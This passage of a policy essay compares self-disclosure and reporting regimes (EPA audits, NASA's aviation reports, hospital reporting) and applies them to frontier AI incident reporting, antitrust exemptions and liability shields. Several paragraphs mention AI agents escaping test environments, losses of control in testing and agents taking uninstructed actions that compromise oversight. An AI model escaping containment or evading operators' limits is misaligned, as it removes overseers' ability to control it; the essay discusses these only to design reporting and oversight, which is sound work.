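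Like the old law, the new one has little to do with catastrophic risk. It covers automated decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, credit and health care. It may produce some evidence about rights to cure, because the attorney general must report in January 2028 and January 2029 on how many cure periods companies received and how many they failed to meet. The right to cure ends in 2030.

### The proposal in "Frontier AI Auditing"

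*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a safe harbour that would cover catastrophic risks, including misuse of models for cyberattacks. It would protect auditors and researchers, but not developers that report their own violations.

They argue that an auditor may be unable to afford a lawsuit. It usually has far less money than the developer it examines, and its fee is small compared with the harm a frontier model could do. It may therefore decline to audit the most dangerous systems, where an independent check is most useful. It might also fear that a developer would sue if an honest report lowered the developer's share price.

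Auditors and researchers would get the protections against lawsuits and account suspensions that Longpre and colleagues proposed for outside testers, on similar conditions. They would still be responsible for breaking other laws, and in a dispute they would have to show that they had met the conditions.

Brundage and colleagues also want to avoid a "liability gap" in which neither the developer nor the auditor is liable for harm within the scope of the audit. They are wary of shielding developers from liability too, and warn that giving companies "something for nothing" would leave almost everyone worse off.

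Their proposal could nonetheless lead developers to disclose their own violations more often, because hidden violations are more likely to be discovered if outsiders can test and audit without fear. In the table above, raising the chance of detection from 10% to 20% leads every company to accept a waiver that none would have accepted before.

### The US environmental audit policy

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has decades of experience with reduced penalties for self-disclosure. It adopted its audit policy in 1995, and EPA (2000) set out the revised version that still applies. To qualify for the full reduction, a company must meet nine conditions:

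- it found the violation through an audit or a system for checking compliance;
- it found it voluntarily, and not through monitoring that the law already required;
- it reported the violation in writing within 21 days of discovering it;
- it acted before the government or a private plaintiff would probably have identified the problem;
- it corrected the violation, normally within 60 days, and repaired any harm;
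- it took steps to prevent a recurrence;
- it had not had the same or a closely related violation at that facility in the previous three years, and the violation was not part of a wider pattern;
- the violation caused no serious harm, posed no imminent and substantial danger, and did not breach an existing order or agreement;
- it cooperated with the agency.

The 21 days begin when anyone at the company has an objectively reasonable basis for believing that a violation may have occurred. The 1995 version allowed ten days.

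EPA divides most civil penalties into two parts. One reflects the gravity of the violation, and the other recovers the money the company saved by breaking the rules. A company that meets all nine conditions doesn't pay the gravity part. A company that found the violation by chance fails the first condition, but still gets a 75% reduction in the gravity part if it meets the other eight. EPA also generally won't recommend criminal prosecution of a company that qualifies, though it can still pursue individuals.

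Suppose a violation carries a gravity penalty of $300,000 and saved the company $50,000. A company that found it by chance would pay $125,000, and one that found it through an audit would pay at most $50,000. EPA can still collect the $50,000 so that a company doesn't profit by breaking a rule for years and then reporting it. EPA can waive $225,000 of the gravity penalty for reporting and fixing the violation, and the other $75,000 for having a system that finds violations.

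Many companies have used the policy. By July 1999, about 485 organisations had disclosed violations at more than 1,900 facilities. EHS Daily Advisor quotes EPA as saying that nearly 28,000 facilities made disclosures between 1995 and 2020, and that the agency refused relief because of serious harm or imminent danger fewer than a dozen times. So few refusals might mean that EPA is lenient, or that companies with serious violations did not come forward. The totals also can't show how many violations companies would have found and fixed without the policy.

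### The 1991 amnesty for chemical studies

EPA's most striking result came from a simpler offer it had made earlier, in 1991, when it invited chemical companies to search their files and hand over information they should already have reported. Since 1977, the Toxic Substances Control Act had required them to tell EPA immediately about information suggesting that a chemical posed a substantial risk of injury, and EPA suspected that many had not.

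A company that enrolled agreed to pay $15,000 for each unreported study of effects on people and $6,000 for each other unreported study, up to a total of $1 million. The ordinary maximum penalty was $25,000 for each day of a violation, so withholding one study for a year could in theory lead to a penalty of more than $9 million. The $1 million cap also encouraged companies to disclose everything, because a company with hundreds of unreported animal studies paid nothing more after about the 167th.

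About 120 companies enrolled and turned over roughly 11,000 studies and reports. They paid about $22 million in total, or around $2,000 per document. Some documents probably described risks that companies honestly thought too small to report, and cautious lawyers may have sent in doubtful cases while penalties were low. Even so, the response shows that a great deal of information had stayed in companies' files for more than a decade despite the duty to report it, and that a low, predictable penalty could bring much of it out.

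The amnesty didn't lead companies to run new toxicity tests. The studies they disclosed were already done, and the law required them only to report what they knew. A company that had never studied its chemicals had nothing to disclose or pay, so the amnesty didn't reduce the ignorance that Wagner describes. It could also have encouraged companies to withhold later studies, if they expected another amnesty.

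A similar offer could work well for frontier developers' existing records. California's lawsuit suggests that OpenAI had not disclosed many of its losses of control in testing, and the same may be true of other developers. A regulator could offer all developers a small, fixed penalty for old incidents and test results that they disclose by a set date. The regulator would need to convince developers that the offer would not be repeated, so that they didn't delay later reports in the hope of another.

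### Most disclosures were minor

*Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) compared violations that companies reported under the audit policy in its early years with violations that EPA found through ordinary enforcement. The self-reported violations were typically less serious. They tended to involve failures to file reports or keep records, while EPA's own cases more often involved pollution.

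One possible explanation is that companies fixed serious violations without reporting them, or avoided looking for them. Serious violations may also have been less likely to qualify, because the policy excludes those that cause serious harm. Or the companies willing to audit themselves may have had few serious violations to find.

Kaplow and Shavell's condition suggests another explanation. A reduced penalty works best when the chance of detection is fairly high and the other costs of confessing are low. Both are true of a missing form, because a regulator can easily notice it and filing it late costs little. Reporting years of illegal emissions may lead to lawsuits and expensive new equipment, which the company would still have to pay for if EPA waived its penalty.

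Disclosures about AI would probably follow the same pattern. A developer would readily admit that it had published a report two weeks late, but would be much less willing to admit that a released model had crossed a biological threshold, because it might have to withdraw the model.

### Inspections and self-disclosure

In their 2008 article *Coerced Confessions*, Jodi Short and Michael Toffel used records of disclosures, inspections and other enforcement to compare facilities that disclosed violations under the audit policy with facilities that did not. Facilities were more likely to disclose if the authorities had recently inspected them or taken certain other enforcement measures against them. They were also more likely to disclose if they had immunity from prosecution for the violations they reported.

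Inspectors don't choose facilities at random, so part of this relationship could exist because they visit facilities with more violations to disclose. Short and Toffel used data on each facility's history to reduce this problem, but they couldn't eliminate it. Their main finding is still plausible, because an inspection reminds a facility that its violations could be detected. The result on immunity also suggests that legal protection has some effect of its own.

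*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, a 2011 article by the same researchers, compared changes at facilities that had disclosed violations with changes at similar facilities that had not. After disclosing, facilities were inspected less often, and their compliance and environmental performance improved. This is the best evidence that self-disclosure can accompany real repairs. But a company that has just decided to take compliance seriously might both disclose old violations and improve its performance, in which case the policy would explain less of the improvement.

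Short and Toffel's 2010 study, *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, followed US industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003, some of which had committed to police themselves. Facilities were more likely to keep this commitment if regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and if they had made it without an explicit threat. Those with a poor compliance record were less likely to keep it, so regulators should put the least trust in promises from the companies that most need to change.

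### Whether audits improve compliance

Self-disclosure depends on companies looking for violations, so it matters whether looking leads to lasting improvement. Mary Evans, Lirong Liu and Sarah Stafford tested this in 2011 with a sample of manufacturing facilities in Michigan, a state that protects environmental audits. They found no significant long-run effect of self-audits on compliance with hazardous waste rules, after allowing for other possible differences between facilities that audited themselves and those that didn't.

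Audits may still be useful despite this finding. An audit may fix one problem without changing how often new ones occur, and the study could have missed a small effect. Some facilities counted as not auditing may also have audited privately. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* did find an improvement, but the two studies looked at different groups. Many companies audit without disclosing anything, and those that also report themselves may be unusually committed to improving.

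The Michigan result is a reason for AI policy to reward completed repairs instead of counting audits or tests. EPA's policy does this on paper, since a company that doesn't correct its violation gets no penalty reduction. For a frontier developer, the equivalent would be testing again to show that a new safeguard works.

### Few developers and almost no inspections

American environmental regulators can inspect factories, take samples and compare companies' filings. Nobody routinely does anything similar at frontier developers, so a regulator probably has little chance of discovering a poorly run capability test without being told. The environmental evidence therefore suggests that reduced penalties alone would bring few serious disclosures.

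The yearly audits that Illinois will require from 2028 may make reduced penalties work for one kind of violation, broken promises. If audits raised the chance of detecting a broken promise from 5% to 50%, a reduced penalty would give a developer reason to report it, at the costs assumed in the table. The developer might then report a skipped exercise before the auditor arrived, but it would have no more reason to promise exercises in the first place.

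Companies can often tell when they have broken an environmental rule, because the rules set numerical limits and filing dates. American AI laws have few such rules for testing. A regulator that wanted reports of dangerous capabilities would have to invite them even when the developer had broken no rule, as American aviation regulators do with some safety problems. It could promise not to treat the capability itself as a violation if the developer reported it within a fixed time and kept the model under suitable restrictions.

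A regulator with only a few developers to oversee could get to know each company's testing team and negotiate a repair schedule that fits the problem, which EPA could never have done for 28,000 facilities. It could also spot a company that reported far fewer problems than its competitors. But researchers would find it harder to measure whether the policy works, because they couldn't compare thousands of similar facilities as Short and Toffel did.

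EPA's condition on repeat violations would also need to change. A large chemical company has many facilities, so one disclosure rarely makes all of them ineligible. A frontier developer may release several related models in a year, and better tests could reveal the same weakness in each of them. If a second report within three years did not qualify for the reduction, the developer would have less reason to keep looking for problems. The condition could instead exclude companies that failed to make the repairs they had promised.

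## Confidential reporting of incidents, and sharing between competitors

A lower penalty can persuade a company to admit that it broke a rule, but much of what a developer learns in testing involves no broken rule. Suppose an AI agent escapes its test environment, and an engineer happens to notice and shuts it down. This is a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. The developer faces no penalty that a regulator could reduce, and nobody outside the company is likely to hear about the incident.

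### Why near misses are worth collecting

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. After a controller cleared them to approach, the crew had misunderstood how low they could fly. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

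Near misses are also far more common than accidents. Suppose five AI developers share a weakness in how they isolate models during tests. Models escape ten times a year at each developer because of it, and one escape in 100 does serious harm. A developer that learned only from its own accidents would wait ten years on average for the first. If the five pooled their records, they would have about 50 cases to study in the first year, and there would be a 60% chance that none had caused serious harm.

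A developer gains little by sharing its own cases. Its competitors can learn from them, and a plaintiff may later use the report to prove that the company knew about the weakness. California's lawsuit against OpenAI already relies partly on the company's own reports of lost control. A near miss also has no victim to complain, so a company that keeps quiet will rarely get caught. A reporting system for near misses therefore has to put the reporter at almost no disadvantage.

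### How pilots report their own mistakes

After the TWA crash, the FAA invited pilots to report hazards and promised them limited immunity, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. Since 1976, NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, has collected the reports through the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

A pilot, controller, mechanic or flight attendant sends NASA an account of what happened, with their name and telephone number on a separate strip. NASA's analysts read it and may call the reporter with questions. If they see an urgent hazard, they alert the FAA or others who can fix it, without identifying the reporter. They then stamp the strip with the date, return it to the reporter and keep no copy. They also remove details that could reveal who was involved, and publish many of the reports in a searchable database.

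The FAA's regulations forbid it to use these reports to punish anyone, except where a report concerns an accident or a crime. NASA passes accident and crime reports to the accident investigators or the Justice Department with the names attached.

The FAA may also learn of a violation from another source, such as radar. The pilot can then produce the stamped strip. The FAA may still record the violation, but it will not fine her or suspend her licence if she meets four conditions:

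- the violation was inadvertent;
- it involved no crime or accident, and did not show that she was unqualified or incompetent;
- the FAA has not found her in violation during the previous five years;
- she sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of when she knew or should have known about it.

If a suspension would cost a pilot $20,000 in lost pay, and the FAA has a 1% chance of discovering her mistake, the waiver is worth $200 to her. That is a fair reward for half an hour's writing, and filing the report does not make discovery more likely. Companies that use EPA's audit policy, by contrast, have to disclose their violations to the regulator that can punish them.

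### What two million reports show

NASA has received more than two million reports, and recently about 100,000 a year. It has issued thousands of alerts, which have prompted fixes such as clearer airport markings and corrected charts. People will evidently report their own mistakes in large numbers under these conditions.

Denmark provides better evidence that legal protection itself matters. In 2001 its parliament guaranteed confidentiality and freedom from punishment to aviation staff who reported incidents. Air traffic controllers filed about 980 reports in the first year of the new system, up from about 15 the previous year, according to a 2004 guide from an industry group, the Global Aviation Information Network. The law also made reporting compulsory, so protection may not explain the whole increase.

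The effect on accidents is much harder to measure. Fatal airline accidents have become far rarer since 1976, but airlines have also improved their training and installed equipment that warns of terrain and other aircraft. Counting reports doesn't show how common a hazard is, because reporting is voluntary. A rise in reports about one runway might mean that the runway has become more dangerous or that more pilots have heard about the waiver.

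### What hospitals do with reports

The US Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 lets hospitals report errors and near misses confidentially to a patient-safety organisation, which studies cases from many hospitals and advises them. The Act makes this material privileged, so patients suing for malpractice generally can't obtain it. They can still obtain their medical records, which the hospital would have created anyway. The Act doesn't waive penalties for mistakes.

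By 2019, 59% of general hospitals worked with such an organisation, according to the federal health department's inspector general. Of those, 80% said its feedback had helped them prevent further harm. But these hospitals had chosen the service they were judging, and the Affordable Care Act had given larger hospitals a commercial reason to join or adopt a comparable programme. Hospitals that did not join often said they already had other safety programmes.

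National figures show little sign of a large improvement. The inspector general estimated that 27% of Medicare patients suffered some harm during hospital stays in October 2008 and 25% in October 2018, though the two estimates are not strictly comparable. Another study found that harm became less common between 2010 and 2019 among patients with certain conditions, including heart attacks and pneumonia. Neither result isolates the effect of the 2005 Act.

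Hospitals' experience suggests that AI developers should agree on a reporting format early. The health department did not publish national data from the system until 2019, partly because organisations had recorded events in different ways. In 2017 Florida's Supreme Court ruled that the privilege did not cover reports that state law already required hospitals to make. AI developers must report critical safety incidents under state law, so a similar privilege would probably protect only reports of less serious events, including most near misses.

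### A reporting system for AI developers

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) sets out an early and detailed plan for reporting in AI. Three of its ten authors worked at Google DeepMind. The paper points out that the AI Incident Database contains more than 2,000 reports but covers only harm from AI systems already in use, so it leaves out near misses and dangers that developers find before release.

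| Information to report | Examples | Who would receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Development and deployment | Current and planned training runs, computing power, expected uses | Government only |
| Risks and harms | Test results, accidents, near misses, dangerous capabilities | Government, participating developers, independent experts |
| Mitigations | Safeguards against misuse, monitoring, failures of internal procedures | Government, participating developers, independent experts |

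The division is meant to keep commercially sensitive information away from competitors. Kolt and colleagues concede that the categories overlap, because a new way of controlling a model may also make it a better product.

Only developers that contribute reports would receive them. If five developers each send one useful report, each gets four in return, which gives them a reason to join. But a developer that tests lightly could join, honestly report that it had found almost nothing, and read everyone else's findings. The group would need some minimum standard of testing to prevent that. Restricting reports to contributors could also keep an urgent warning from a new company that has nothing to contribute yet, so reports of serious flaws should probably go to every developer whose models might have them.

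Reciprocity doesn't reduce the legal risk of reporting, and removing names would work much less well in AI than in aviation. There are hundreds of thousands of American pilots but only a handful of frontier developers, so anyone in the industry could guess which company had sent a detailed report about an unusual escape. Confidentiality would therefore have to depend mainly on legal limits on how people could use the reports.

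Kolt and colleagues want the government bodies that receive reports to have technical expertise, good security, independence, and the legal authority to respond. But pilots trusted NASA because it had no authority over them. One agency could collect and analyse the reports, as NASA does, and pass only warnings to the agency that enforces the rules.

The system could also accept reports from individual engineers. Unlike pilots, who mainly fear the regulator, engineers may be more afraid of their employers, so they would need protection from dismissal more than a waiver of fines.

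### What the White House has asked for

In October 2026 three federal agencies published ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, a control incident occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and so compromises the operator's limits or oversight. A near miss is an event that carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one.

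These definitions would cover an agent that escapes from a test, but they exclude one that follows an attacker's hidden instructions, because the agencies count those actions as instructed. They would also exclude a test in which a model designs a pathogen at the testers' request. A reporting system based on these definitions would miss many of the most important results of dangerous-capability tests.

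The president's task force on AI discussed reporting at its first meeting, also in October. According to the White House account quoted by NDTV, the task force would create ways for developers to warn the government early of "breaches, hacks, jailbreaks, and other issues". It discussed no new laws or rules. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that the task force has 120 days from its creation on 4 October to send the president its recommendations, which would make them due around the start of February 2027.

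On 12 November the task force discussed protecting companies that report. Accounts of the meeting differ on which companies it wanted to protect:

- A Reuters report carried by CNA describes two separate subjects. One was standards for AI developers to report safety incidents. The other was how operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies, could disclose attacks and weaknesses without fear of legal consequences.
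- Geller, in *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks*, writes that the task force encouraged agencies not to take enforcement action against companies whose defences AI had overwhelmed.
- Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, relaying Bloomberg, describes the aim as getting AI companies to report. It adds that the task force asked agencies to limit liability for 12 months, with a possible extension.

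The relief is probably for organisations attacked with AI, which might include AI companies that suffer an attack. Reuters took its account from the administration's statement, while Bloomberg relied on an unnamed official. That official's reasoning also fits victims better. The official said agencies might be judging companies by outdated standards, which makes more sense for a bank whose defences were reasonable until AI models improved than for a developer whose own model did the hacking.

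On this reading, the recommendation offers a developer no protection for reporting its own model's behaviour. Shorouk News notes that in October the task force had warned developers to report and fix incidents or face unspecified consequences. The relief could still affect developers indirectly, because if victims report attacks sooner, a developer that says nothing is more likely to get caught, which makes a reduced penalty for self-disclosure more attractive.

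The relief also depends on agencies following the recommendation, and it would not stop lawsuits by states or private parties. Infobae's *El grupo de asesores de IA de Trump busca que bancos* (2026) points out that the statement does not say whether reporting would be voluntary or how the relief would fit with existing law on sharing cybersecurity information.

### The 2015 law on sharing cyber threats

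That law, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, protects companies that monitor their networks for attacks or share information about threats and defences with the government or each other. The law firm Wiley explains in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) that the protection covers liability, competition law, confidentiality and regulatory enforcement.

The Act protects companies for sharing information, but not for the conduct that information describes. If a developer sent its competitors details of an attack its model had carried out, it would be protected from claims over sending them, but the victim could still sue over the attack. The Act covers only cybersecurity, which clearly includes a method of breaking into a network and might include a technique for getting past a model's safeguards, but does not include a model's ability to help with a biological weapon.

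The protection may also lapse. The Act was due to expire on 30 September 2026, but a stopgap extended it to December. *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that on 2 November, 35 industry groups were pressing Congress to renew it. Short extensions make it risky to build a reporting system on the Act, because a company deciding whether to share a problem can't know whether next month's reports will have the same protection.

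The lapse would also affect Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that the White House (2026) announced in July to coordinate the repair of software flaws. AI developers and infrastructure companies can report flaws to it that their models have found in other people's software. Reporting such a flaw embarrasses the software's maker more than the AI developer, so AI developers have less reason to keep it secret. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* notes that Gold Eagle does not replace the channels for reporting active incidents.

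### Senator Warner's bill

A bill from Senator Mark Warner, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, would create a broader, voluntary system for reporting AI incidents. The federal standards agency NIST would have a year to set it up for companies, public bodies, nonprofits and researchers. The bill defines a safety incident as an event that materially increases the risk of endangering life, health, property or the environment, which would include many near misses.

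NIST would review the reports, identify causes and publish selected incidents in a public database. It would consult the developer before publishing and remove the names of those affected unless they agreed to be named. The reports would be exempt from federal and state public records laws, and sending one would not waive any legal privilege.

The last provision would avoid a problem with the lenders' self-test privilege, which a lender loses if it voluntarily gives its results to an agency. But most AI test results aren't privileged in the first place. The bill's reporting provisions don't provide immunity from enforcement or lawsuits, and a plaintiff could probably still demand the developer's own copy of a report. Like NASA, NIST has little power to punish, but the bill would not give developers anything like the pilots' waiver.

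The bill combines voluntary reporting with compulsory access to models. At least 21 days before releasing a frontier model, a developer would have to give the National Security Agency access to it, including its weights. After a notice, a developer that had failed to do so would have seven days to withdraw the model and provide access, or be fined at least $100,000 a day. Compulsory access could reveal dangers that a developer had chosen not to report, although the agency might have only three weeks to find them before release.

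The bill, S.5061, was still pending in September, according to Faegre Drinker (2026). It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

### Why cooperation can break competition law

Sharing reports with competitors creates a separate legal risk. American competition law prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrict trade, and anyone injured by an illegal agreement can sue for three times their losses.

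Cooperation on testing methods is usually lawful. A court would weigh its benefits against any harm to competition, and a better test for dangerous capabilities has obvious benefits. The antitrust risk grows if competitors also share prices, customers or release dates at the same meetings, because they could use that information to compete less. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise competition concerns.

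An agreement to delay a release is much riskier, because customers lose access to a product and each company gives up the chance to win business from the others. A safety motive may not be a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered the case of an engineers' society that barred its members from competing on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public, but the Court refused to accept safety as a reason for suppressing competition and left such exceptions to Congress.

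Competitors that cooperate on safety can also agree to limit it. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of using joint research on pollution controls to delay introducing them, and the companies settled the case. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had used technical meetings to agree not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. AI developers that meet to improve their tests could similarly agree not to test beyond a modest common standard.

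### Representative Latta's amendment

In June 2026 Representative Bob Latta proposed an exemption for AI in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Latta, 2026). The amendment covers risks including weapons development, damage to critical infrastructure, loss of human control and model theft.

The amendment has two exemptions. The first would allow companies to share information or assistance in good faith to identify, test for or reduce one of these risks. It would not permit price-fixing, dividing up a market, boycotts or exchanging price and cost information. A company receiving the information would need internal controls to limit other uses of it.

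The second exemption would allow companies to coordinate delays or limits on releasing, training or testing AI. They would first have to notify the Attorney General and the FTC in writing, describing the risk and the proposed restriction. They would not need approval or have to wait for an answer. The notice would be exempt from public records requests, so customers might never learn why a product was delayed.

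This exemption could cover an agreement to do less testing. Such an agreement might be sensible if a test was likely to let a model escape and companies wanted to pause the test until they had better containment. But companies could also use safety as an excuse to drop an expensive test. To guard against this, the text requires that their exclusive purpose be to reduce the risk, with no more than an insubstantial part of the cooperation serving any other purpose.

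The exemption is an affirmative defence, so a company sued under competition law would have to prove on the balance of probabilities that it met the conditions, including good faith and exclusive purpose. That would be difficult for a developer whose own product was behind schedule and would benefit from a delay. The Attorney General or the FTC could also ask a court to stop the cooperation, and the amendment would provide no immunity if either decided that the companies were acting in bad faith. A cautious lawyer would therefore still worry about relying on the exemption.

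It is unclear whether the House adopted the amendment. The continuing dispute over a waiver suggests that it has not become law.

### Whether developers need a waiver

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has asked for a narrow waiver of competition law so that developers can coordinate on safety. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson opposes the waiver, while OpenAI thinks developers don't need one. Their disagreement depends partly on what the developers want to do together.

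OpenAI's view is fairly convincing for shared tests and warnings, because present law probably already allows them. Each developer can also lawfully hold back its own model, but an agreement between developers to delay is riskier, because private plaintiffs can challenge it even if the government promises not to. Only Congress can remove that risk, and the carmakers' history is a good reason for it to be careful.

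The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984 offers a more modest approach. It covers joint research, including testing and the exchange of research information, and Congress later extended it to joint production and standard-setting. Courts must weigh a venture's benefits against its harm rather than treat it as automatically illegal. If the companies notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of their agreement, successful plaintiffs recover only their actual losses instead of triple damages. If a venture had a 10% chance of being held liable for $100 million in losses, notification would reduce its expected payment from $30 million to $10 million.

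| Cooperation | Present competition risk | Latta's amendment | 1984 Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing test methods or warnings | Usually low | Exempt if in good faith and only for safety | Covered as research |
| Running tests together | Usually low | Same exemption | Covered as research |
| Agreeing to delay a model | High | Exempt after written notice | Probably outside the Act |
| Sharing prices or costs | High | Not exempt under the information-sharing provision | Generally outside the Act |

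Companies had registered about 800 ventures under the 1984 Act by 2000, so they were willing to notify the government in return for limited protection. Some would have worked together anyway and registered as an easy precaution, so we can't tell from this figure how many ventures the Act caused.

Frontier developers can already use the 1984 Act for joint testing. The notices they file under it are public but need not reveal research results, and anyone harmed by anticompetitive conduct can still recover their losses. A developer that refuses to run joint tests because of competition law should have to explain why the Act's protection isn't enough. If Congress also wants to let developers agree to delay releases, it could require the government to approve each delay and set an end date, so that competitors can't decide among themselves how long customers must wait.

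## Liability shields for developers that pass an audit or follow a standard

Permission to cooperate does not protect developers from lawsuits by people their models injure. Several legislatures have considered offering that protection in exchange for safety work. If a developer let an outside auditor examine its model, followed a recognised standard or published certain documents, anyone the model later injured would find it harder, or impossible, to win compensation.

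A liability shield encourages testing only if developers that don't test stay liable. In the earlier worked example, a developer tests because it might otherwise have to pay for $500 million of harm. If a law shields any developer that publishes a policy from that liability, a developer that has published one has no legal reason to pay for a test.

### Four strengths of protection

Suppose an auditor passes a model in January. In March an engineer warns that an update has weakened the model's safeguards, and the developer ignores her. In May criminals use the model to break into a hospital's computer systems, and the hospital sues the developer for negligence.

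The law could treat the January audit as evidence of due care. The jury would hear about both the audit and the engineer's warning, and decide whether the developer had been careful enough.

Under a presumption of due care, the court would assume that the developer was careful until the hospital produced evidence that it wasn't. This protects the developer less than it may seem to, because anyone claiming negligence already has to prove carelessness. The engineer's warning would probably overcome the presumption.

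An affirmative defence gives the developer much stronger protection. If the developer proves that it held a valid certificate in May, it wins despite the warning, unless the statute has an exception for ignored warnings.

Immunity means the developer isn't liable at all for the harms the statute covers. A court can often dismiss such a claim before the plaintiff has obtained any internal documents, so any warning in them might never come out. In practice, immunity can be hard to distinguish from an affirmative defence, because a developer claiming immunity usually has to show that it met the statute's conditions.

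The table places the main proposals on this scale. The RISE Act is a US Senate bill about AI that doctors, lawyers and other professionals use.

| Text | What the developer must do | Effect on a victim's lawsuit | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813, March 2025 | Have the model certified by a private body | Affirmative defence, except for intentional misconduct | Replaced |
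| California SB 813, May 2025 | Same | Presumption of reasonable care | Replaced |
| California SB 813, as enacted | Undergo a voluntary audit | The audit is relevant evidence | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Publish a safety protocol and a transparency report | Immunity for catastrophes, unless intentional or reckless | Stalled |
| RISE Act | Publish documents about the model | Immunity for errors in professional use | In committee |
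| EU AI Act | Follow the code of practice | None directly; the code can affect fines | In force |

### How California's SB 813 lost its shield

The California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB813 Latest Draft* (2025) was the first version of the bill to deal with AI. It would require the Attorney General to designate private certifiers for three years at a time. Each certifier would propose its own methods for auditing models, covering risks such as cyberattacks, weapons and models that escape control. A developer whose model was certified when someone was injured would have an affirmative defence against claims for injury or property damage. The law firm Pillsbury suggested that developers could treat certification as a "strategic asset".

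The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025) called the bill's liability shield "near total immunity". The committee gave the example of a company that buys certified software for self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems, and puts the cars on the road anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family could recover nothing from the company or the developer. The committee also noted that Fathom, the organisation sponsoring the bill, hoped to become a certifier itself.

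The bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to replace the defence with a presumption of due care that would protect only developers and that victims could rebut with admissible evidence. The Appropriations Committee then held the bill back on 23 May 2025, according to Plural Policy (2025). When the bill returned in January 2026, the California Senate Rules Committee's *California AI Standards and Safety Commission* (2026) listed no liability protection among the bill's provisions, although the cost estimate still mentioned the presumption.

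Governor Gavin Newsom signed the final version of SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) is mostly about auditors. It requires a state agency to develop criteria by the start of 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations" with expertise in assessing AI risks, but it doesn't require developers to hire one.

One sentence of the original protection survives, in a much weaker form. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI model, the fact that an audit took place under a standard identified by the state is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". This probably adds little to existing law, because courts can already consider whether a company followed sound safety standards, as the Consumer Attorneys of California, who opposed the 2025 version, pointed out. The sentence might stop a judge from excluding an audit as irrelevant. But it doesn't specify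 which side the audit should help, so a victim could presumably use the audit to show that the developer had learned of a weakness.

The new sentence would probably have only a tiny effect on testing. If it cut a careful developer's chance of having to pay from 30% to 25%, the threshold for testing in the worked example would fall only from 0.22 to 0.21.

The shield had little support by the end. Consumer groups said it would protect companies at victims' expense, and the companies themselves objected to the certifiers. The California Chamber of Commerce told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the Attorney General's office lacked technical expertise and that the bill kept industry out of the certifying bodies. Dropping the shield probably made the bill easier to pass, because it removed the consumer groups' main complaint. It also left developers with little reason to volunteer for an audit,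 and by January 2026 the trade association TechNet was complaining that the bill lacked "clear incentives".

### Illinois's immunity for catastrophes

The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) offered developers the strongest protection and required the least of them. Senator Bill Cunningham introduced it in February. A developer would not be liable for "critical harms" if it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Critical harms meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The shield did not cover smaller harms, so a negligent developer could have been liable for seriously injuring 99 people but not 100.

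The exception for recklessness could have made it legally safer for developers not to test their models, because recklessness usually means consciously disregarding a known risk. A developer that found its model could help someone design a pathogen, and released it anyway, might lose its immunity, but it would probably have kept that immunity if it had never run the test.

The bill also let developers agree to follow the EU's safety requirements, or make a suitable agreement with a federal agency, instead of meeting its publication requirements. Either agreement might have involved serious testing, but a developer could have chosen the easier option of publishing the documents.

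Munis (2026) reports in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* that OpenAI supported the Illinois bill in April, and that Anthropic opposed it as a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that liability for highly dangerous activities doesn't typically depend on the defendant's state of mind, and that intent would be very hard to prove in a case about AI. Gabriel Weil of Touro University called the approach "pretty indefensible" because developers would get almost complete protection for meeting a very weak requirement. Munis also reports that the bill had no way to enforce the safety plans it asked for.

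OpenAI retreated in May, when its representative, Caitlin Niedermeyer, told the Illinois Senate in written testimony that the company did not support the liability safe harbour. *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026) quotes her explanation that OpenAI had backed SB 3444 to help harmonise state and national rules, and that some people had mistaken its silence on liability for an endorsement. That is a little hard to accept, since the immunity was the bill's central provision. According to the Illinois General Assembly, the Senate sent the bill back to its Assignments Committee on 22 May. The legislature instead passed SB 315, which requires audits.

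### Senator Lummis's RISE Act

Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act in June 2025. Her office's *Rise Act Text* would make a developer immune from civil liability for errors its product made while a "learned professional", such as a doctor or lawyer, was using it to serve a client. In return, the developer would have to publish a model card, which describes the model, and a model specification, which sets out how it should behave. It could redact trade secrets only if they were unrelated to safety.

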